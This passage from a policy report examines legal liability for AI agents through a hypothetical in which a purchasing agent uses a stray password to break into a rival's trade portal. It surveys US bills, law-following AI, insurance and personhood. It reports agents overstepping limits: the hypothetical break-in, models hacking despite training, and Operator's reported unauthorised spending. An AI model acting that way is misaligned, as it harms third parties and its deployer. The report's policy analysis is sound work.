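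The furniture maker would probably escape liability as the operator, because its manager knew nothing about the password. But accounts of the bill differ on this point, and many cases would depend on which version Congress chose. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the bill as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A manager who had read about agents using stray passwords, and connected the whole mailbox anyway, might be reckless without knowing what this agent would do. "Reckless design" is also a higher standard for developers than "should have known", since it requires awareness of the risk.

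Johnson reports that Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not bring a CFAA charge under the present law, doubts that amending it would help, because hacking law is supposed to be technology-neutral. A special rule for AI agents would treat a company more harshly for a badly contained agent than for a badly written ordinary program that did the same damage. Hawley and Murphy could defend such a rule by arguing that ordinary programs seldom search for passwords.

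A stronger objection is that the bill would attach criminal penalties to carelessness. Security researchers would be among the most exposed, because they build agents that can hack to help companies find their own weaknesses. They always know what their agents can do, so their guilt would depend on whether a jury later considered their safeguards reasonable. Publishers of open models face a related problem, because users can remove safeguards after downloading a model. Limiting the clause to civil liability would answer much of this criticism and still compensate the rival. Ohm similarly proposed to the senators that victims have a right to sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an AI agent commits a cyberattack.

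Another Senate bill, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, would make some access by AI agents lawful. It would let people appoint "custodial user agents" to act for them on large online platforms, which would have to admit those agents on fair terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Amazon could then no longer exclude an outside shopping agent simply because it preferred its own. The bill would not excuse the furniture maker's agent, because the furniture maker had no right to use the rival's portal. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user.

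### Giving the agent its own legal duties

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse instructions that would break them. They would have the law impose duties on the agent itself without giving it any rights, so it would not have to become a full legal person. For the riskiest uses, above all in government, they suggest that nobody should deploy an agent without first showing that it follows the law.

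The main benefit is prevention, since every other repair begins after the rival has lost $50,000. An agent of this kind would find the password, recognise that the rival had not authorised it to log in, and stop or ask the manager.

A legal duty on the agent could still help the rival if the agent broke in anyway. AI agents currently owe nobody a duty. If the law gave them one, a court could attribute the agent's breach to the furniture maker, as it could an employee's. A legislature would still have to decide what counts as intent for software. The agent's logs and notes are the obvious candidates, though the notes are an imperfect guide to why it acted.

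It can also be hard to know what the law requires. Suppose the rival had emailed the password to the furniture maker three years earlier, when the two companies shared a large order, and never cancelled it. Lawyers could argue about whether the permission had lapsed. An agent that refused every legally doubtful act would be useless for much ordinary business, while one that acted whenever it could construct an argument would behave like an unscrupulous lawyer. Obeying unjust laws can also cause harm. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is therefore most convincing for serious, well-defined crimes and least convincing for the many small rules that people routinely interpret with common sense.

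Whether an AI agent obeys a legal duty also depends on engineering. Companies already train their models not to hack other people's computers, but some of the models have done it anyway. A legal duty gives the developer a reason to try harder, but only if somebody pays when the agent breaches it.

### Registration, insurance and personhood

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against that status, and the Commission did not propose it.

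A register would tell victims who was behind an agent, but the rival already knows that. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so if the rival cannot prove that anyone at the furniture maker knew or was careless, the insurer owes nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore addresses the problem of companies that cannot pay, but one of the other repairs must first make the company liable. A compensation fund that paid victims regardless of fault would avoid this problem, as would the rival's own insurance against cyberattacks.

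Insurers are best at pricing small, frequent losses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's agent Operator, which reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation and might have done much greater damage through the same weakness. Such large losses are harder to insure because one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026.

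Legal personhood would let the rival sue the AI agent by name, but the rival would still have to prove that the agent acted knowingly, which requires some rule about what knowledge means for software. Even if the rival won, the agent could pay damages only if it owned something. A business could limit its losses by giving each agent a small bank account and letting the agent go bankrupt, which is the main reason many lawyers oppose personhood.

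The best argument for personhood concerns the AI system's incentives rather than compensation. Goldstein and Salib, two of the scholars behind the "A-corp", argued in 2024 that AI systems should have basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI system with something to lose would have more reason to cooperate with humans and to respond to fines. This assumes that AI systems will have stable goals of their own and will value what they own. If they do not, personhood would mostly benefit the people who would otherwise have to pay.

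The bans on AI personhood in Idaho, Utah and other states settle the question there for now and rule out fining the agent itself. They would probably not prevent an A-corp, because its legal person is a company with human owners. They also do not help the rival, because denying the agent personhood does not make anyone else liable for what it did.

### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law instead of regulation. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, consider it better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Roll Call reports that AI executives signed a White House commitment to certain safety values on 29 September 2026, and that Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

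One reason to wait before passing new laws is that courts have adapted negligence and product liability to cars, drugs and software without a separate statute for each. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem. Ohm also praised the flexibility of the common law at the Senate hearing, but he asked Congress for strict liability as well.

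Bessent's position depends on a liability that existing law does not always impose, as the trade portal case shows. If the price list is a trade secret, the rival has a reasonable claim under trade-secret law, because that law partly uses an objective test. If the agent had merely looked around and left, the rival would have to rely on negligence, and many American courts do not let a business recover purely financial losses from another business it has no contract with. The rival's $50,000 loss could easily fall under that rule.

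Some Republicans would combine new AI liability with limits on state regulation. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would create negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers while overriding state regulation of AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. AB 316 is an obvious target for such a clause because it applies only to AI. For the rival, replacing AB 316 with a federal duty of care would be a good trade, as long as the duty came with a right to sue.

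### Statutes that write intent back in

Some legislators have made liability depend more on intent. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits people from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Showing that a system disadvantages a protected group is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the developer or deployer 60 days to correct the violation.

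The Act's intent requirement protects businesses from penalties for results they did not want, which addresses their fear of liability for every error. It also leaves the typical harm from an AI agent outside the statute. Nobody deployed the purchasing agent to break into a portal, so the furniture maker has not violated the Act. By contrast, Mobley's remaining claims in *Mobley v. Workday* have survived because federal law lets him challenge a hiring tool's effects without proving intent.

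SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would go further by protecting developers of frontier models, defined partly by a computing cost of more than $100 million, from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. The protection would cover negligence, but only if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would instead make developers liable for much the same harms regardless of fault. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence, and proving recklessness would be harder still.

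### Which of these are law

Few of these measures bind anyone yet. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, showed only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. Sources differ on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. The senators' own press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said only that they had announced it, and LaCasse described plans to introduce it.

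| Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Introduced in 2025 and referred to a Senate committee |
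| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Introduced in the Senate by July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Sponsors announced its introduction in September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Draft released in October 2026 |
| Blackburn proposal | Discussion draft |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill before the state legislature |

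The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.
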